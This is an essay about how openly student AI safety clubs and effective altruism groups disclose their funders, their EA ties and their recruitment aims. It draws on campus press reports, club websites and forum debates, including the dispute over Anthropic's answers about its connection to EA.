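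The second vote is less damning than it sounds because the claim combined honesty with tone. An organiser who thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely could vote against sounding doomy without wanting to mislead anybody. Another might expect a catastrophe and vote the same way because saying so would scare students off, which would be avoidance. The vote doesn't distinguish between them. Eight people wanted to discuss the claim, more than for almost any other, but the published summary has no separate conclusion about it. It records only that groups should be upfront about their focus on catastrophic risk and have a lot of latitude in how they explain it.

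Neither vote was about EA, and no claim on the list concerned whether a club should disclose its funders or its ties to EA. The votes are therefore some evidence that organisers want to be open about their clubs' purpose, but almost no evidence about whether they are open about the clubs' origins.

A club can easily be frank about AI risk and silent about its ties to EA. The Washington Post reported an example in a story that the Anchorage Daily News republished as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student mailing lists about a for-credit seminar on AI safety. He warned of human extinction and offered free bubble tea. He had come to the subject through Stanford's EA club, but he did not mention EA or longtermism.

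The seminar's silence about EA was at least partly avoidance, even if EA also seemed irrelevant to a seminar on AI, because Stanford's EA organisers had wanted a separate AI group partly to reach students without a direct association with EA. This was probably a mild case of concealment, since students learned the most alarming thing about the subject before they signed up, and the plan for the group was on a public forum, though few of them would have read it there.

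Organisers at the University of Buenos Aires played down catastrophic risk at first. They presented their course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society, and let the readings introduce the heavier topics. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she had expected. She kept attending, so she presumably didn't feel tricked, but anyone who did would probably have left without telling the organisers.

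*Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, a 2025 essay on EA's turn towards AI, raises the worry that a course's purpose could disappear altogether. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used a summary reading that covered discrimination, copyright infringement and self-driving car accidents before the dangers the writer cared about. The writer had met several people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. These are one person's encounters, but they suggest that a course can have "AI safety" in its name and still leave students unsure what its designers want.

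### What clubs disclose on their websites

AI Safety Initiative Groningen, a Dutch club, disclosed much more about its funding than most readers would expect. On its *About us* page, as it stood in September 2025, the organisers named Open Philanthropy as their funder, described the application process and quoted the purpose of the grant. Their only obligation was to send the funder a report of at least two paragraphs on how they had used the money. They also reported the criticism that Open Philanthropy was skewing AI research and policy towards harms from systems that mostly don't exist yet. They listed the funder's personal and financial ties to AI companies, explained why they had accepted the money anyway, and invited readers to disagree.

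AI Safety Initiative Groningen told students who its funder was, what the funder wanted and what the club owed in return, without using the words "effective altruism". A student who wanted to know whether the club was connected with the movement would have had to recognise the names or look them up. The organisers probably didn't mean to hide the connection, because anyone who searched for the funder would soon find it. What they told students was also more useful than the label would have been.

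MIT AI Alignment is less forthcoming about money. *Get Involved*, its guide for autumn 2026 applicants, doesn't name the club's funders or mention EA. It describes the topics of the introductory course, the experience of the people who lead it, and the benefits for members, which include a 24-hour office, computing resources and small discussions with researchers. It also lists employers of former members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, so an applicant can work out what sort of career the organisers have in mind.

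The information is public if students know where to look. Open Philanthropy announced its 2024 grant for the Harvard and MIT clubs in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Student AI Safety Groups*. The MIT guide names the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which received the money, but only as a partner in running programming courses.

The omission could be simple habit, since most student clubs don't list their funders either. But a permanently open office and a share of a seven-figure grant are unusual for a student club, and members have more reason to wonder where the money comes from when a club spends more on them.

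The Virginia AI Security Initiative, a club at the University of Virginia, is also open about its aims. In August 2026, it described itself on its home page as a community for reducing the risks of advanced AI, including existential risks, and promised to connect members with mentors and careers in the field. It did not mention a funder or EA there.

A club's home page may leave out things that organisers explain over dinner in the first week. Still, the club could tell applicants in one sentence that its money comes from Kairos, which gets money from a foundation that also supports EA groups. A club funded by its student union could say so in one sentence too.

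A group's failure to name its donors can also attract press coverage. Protos pointed out that Irreplaceable, a campaign recruiting students for walkouts, disclosed no donors on its public pages. Meanwhile, the founder of an AI safety fellowship had told the EA community that the campaign came from the Center for AI Safety. Irreplaceable isn't a student club, but a club could make the same mistake. If a group explains its origins to insiders but not to the students it recruits, a critic who finds the explanation can present it as a secret.

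### EA groups that recruit for AI safety

A student who joins an EA group expects to compare ways of doing good. If the organisers run the group mainly to find AI safety researchers, its name misleads her about what they hope she will do. That is arguably worse than an AI safety club's silence about EA, because that club's members at least know which career the organisers want them to consider.

Some of the evidence for this charge comes from student journalists at the University of Pennsylvania. Reporters for 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) attended the first general meeting of the university's revived EA group. Hazem, its president, told the audience that training one guide dog in America cost about $40,000, enough to pay for eye surgery that would save 2,000 people in Africa from blindness. He told the magazine that worries about AI had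 made him consider a career in AI safety. He also said that, by EA's reasoning, leading a club multiplies a person's impact because they can convince others to do good too.

Opening with the example of blindness didn't make the meeting deceptive. Global health is a real part of EA, and Hazem spoke openly about AI to a reporter. The meeting would have been deceptive if he had chosen the example to attract students he planned to steer towards AI, but nothing in the article suggests he did.

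Crystal Lin's complaint is more serious. She was co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, which received money and mentoring from CEA. The club's stated aim was to introduce students to EA's ideas, but she found this hard to do without also telling them they should choose careers to match. She told 34th Street Magazine that she quit because "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt". She objected to career recruitment in general, not only for AI safety. Still, if a co-president felt used for someone else's goal, newcomers were unlikely to know what that goal was.

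Two reports have raised suspicions about Harvard's EA group. Reporters working on The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (March 2023) asked to sit in on the group's introductory fellowship. After some back-and-forth, one of the group's two chairs suggested the second week, on global health. He may have chosen it for convenience, or because it was EA's least controversial subject. Either way, the reporters saw a genuine session, but readers who knew only about that week would have had a poor idea of the whole course.

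The Harvard Salient later asked the psychologist Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to the same group, about its outside connections. He said he had not known of its ties to the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), which supports EA groups. He also said he would step down if he thought the group cared more about longtermism and "AI doomerism" than about effective philanthropy. The group has no duty to satisfy Pinker's preferences, but he is entitled to an accurate account of its balance of causes because that would affect whether he keeps lending the group his name.

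The Salient also claims that organisations such as Kairos ultimately help only students who profess complete loyalty to EA. But the entry conditions of the Pathfinder Fellowship concern AI safety and don't require applicants to hold any view of EA.

McCurdy opposed this kind of recruitment in her 2023 post. She thought it was generally bad to build an EA group to convince people to enter particular careers, and that a group should introduce new ideas and connect people with opportunities. She added this as a disclaimer because, in some of her arguments, she valued EA groups partly as a source of people for AI safety.

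By 2025, some people in the movement proposed a different solution, which was to state the focus on AI openly. *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?* describes their argument that EA's recruitment programmes had always, to some degree, measured their success by how many people moved into AI careers. On this view, a programme with AI in its name is more honest with participants about what its organisers hope they will do.

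The writer replied that this begs the question by assuming that the organisers had wanted AI safety workers all along. Arguably, they had wanted people to do the most good, which would make the comparison of causes a real part of the programme. A participant whose talents and motivation suited work on animals might have done more good there, and the organisers should have been glad to hear that they were wrong about AI.

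The argument and the reply can both be right, because they describe different organisers. An organiser who would be disappointed if a student compared causes carefully and chose animal welfare would be more honest running an AI safety club, but if the organiser would be just as pleased, an AI safety name would describe the group less accurately. What organisers do after students choose is better evidence of their aims than what they say about themselves. At Columbia, anyone who saw Banerjee follow up with only the participants who chose AI safety would have had good reason to think the group was recruiting for it, whatever he believed about his motives.

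An EA group whose organisers mostly prioritise AI can avoid concealment by telling applicants so. Scott Alexander was similarly direct in *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, where he wrote that the movement was trying especially hard that year because "the AGI clock is ticking", and that it needed talented people to turn new donations into results. The meetups were meant to be fun, with at most five minutes of recruitment, but anyone who came because of his post could have known why he was advertising them.

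### When somebody asks

An organiser can most easily slip from not mentioning EA into evading questions about it at the activities fair. Suppose Tom helps run both groups and is looking after the AI safety club's table. He can describe the course all afternoon without mentioning EA, because most visitors want to know what they will read and whether there is dinner. If someone asks whether the club is "an EA thing", he could answer that the clubs are separate, that he helps run both, and that some of the money comes from a funder they share. If he recommends the EA group to a visitor, he should mention that he is on its committee, or the recommendation will sound more independent than it is.

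Tom also shouldn't try to win over a sceptic by sneering at effective altruists. *Whither cause prioritization* accepts that people in AI safety don't have to foreground EA, but argues that many have started actively disparaging it. In its view, this is a mistake even as strategy, because outsiders can easily trace many AI safety ideas back to EA.

Reporters ask the same question, but come better prepared. The best-known case involves a company, Anthropic. When Wired asked about its connection with EA in early 2025, its president, Daniela Amodei, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and didn't identify with the term, which she thought was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

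*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their ...*, a forum post from that March, called it dishonest to suggest that Anthropic had no strong ties to EA. It pointed out that Askell and chief executive Dario Amodei were among the first 70 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and that three of EA's largest funders had been early investors in Anthropic. The company could have answered that many of its staff were motivated by EA principles. A commenter added that Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding page had described the couple as excited about effective altruism.

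Both quoted answers could be literally true. Someone can know a great deal about a movement without being the expert on it, and can stop identifying with it after eight years. The critics objected to the overall impression they gave, which would make the answers evasions rather than denials.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said in defence that the quotes were misleading in isolation. The employee wouldn't have said them, but thought it was very hard to look good when a journalist searches your past statements for the most damning ones. Another commenter thought most people would find it mean to quote a wedding page. Elsewhere, someone argued that keeping a distance from EA could protect the movement. Bankman-Fried had talked about EA constantly, which hurt the movement when FTX collapsed, and a company that keeps its distance can do EA less damage if it later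 disgraces itself.

That last argument is a better reason to keep EA out of advertisements than to give evasive answers. It also leaves out the harm to others. One commenter on the Anthropic post described a tragedy of the commons, in which each person avoids the label to protect themselves and the movement loses the people whose association would improve its reputation. On a campus, this harms the EA group, which may have trained the AI safety club's president.

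In a similar but smaller case, The Harvard Salient called the difference between answers from NEST's two leaders "double-speak". Sarah Bluhm said that NEST gives student groups advice and resources, and that student leaders choose their own programming. Matt Reardon said that NEST's staff might also arrange speakers, organise food and meet interested students one to one. These answers are compatible, since staff can book a speaker whom the students have chosen, but Reardon's was more informative. If both leaders had described the practical help, the paper would have had less to criticise.

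### People who call themselves "EA adjacent"

Some people who work closely with effective altruists describe themselves only as "EA adjacent". The 2025 essay that became the forum discussion *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* argued that this habit had spread after FTX collapsed and had mostly backfired. The essay did not object to people dropping the label or talking about AI safety without mentioning EA. Its concern was how they answered direct questions about their involvement, because anyone who knows enough to ask can probably check the answer. It suggested replies such as admitting to several years of involvement, expressing sympathy for the core ideas and then explaining how one's present work differs.

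Readers gave other reasons for avoiding the label. One compared using it to a liberal Episcopalian saying "I'm Christian" to someone who has only heard of Mormons, which would be true but give the wrong idea. Another thought people discount the opinions of anyone who belongs to a team, as they would a Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win. A newcomer who agreed with many of EA's principles expected the label to suggest a man in tech or finance who reads a lot of blog posts. Several people in Britain had apparently avoided it well before FTX because they thought of EA as a question rather than an identity.

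A club president may share any of these good reasons not to call oneself an effective altruist, but they don't justify withholding facts. The essay rejects "I don't do labels" as an answer, since people can use a label and then explain how far it applies. A president could decline the label and still say that she took an EA fellowship two years ago, found the case for AI safety there and no longer goes to EA dinners.

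But people may not know why they avoid the label. One reader who sometimes used "EA adjacent" listed possible motives including worries about future jobs, a wish to seem more persuasive and unconscious concern about status. The reader admitted being tempted to settle on the most flattering explanation, such as a strategic choice to help AI safety. An organiser who leaves EA off the club's website could make the same mistake and sincerely believe that EA was irrelevant.
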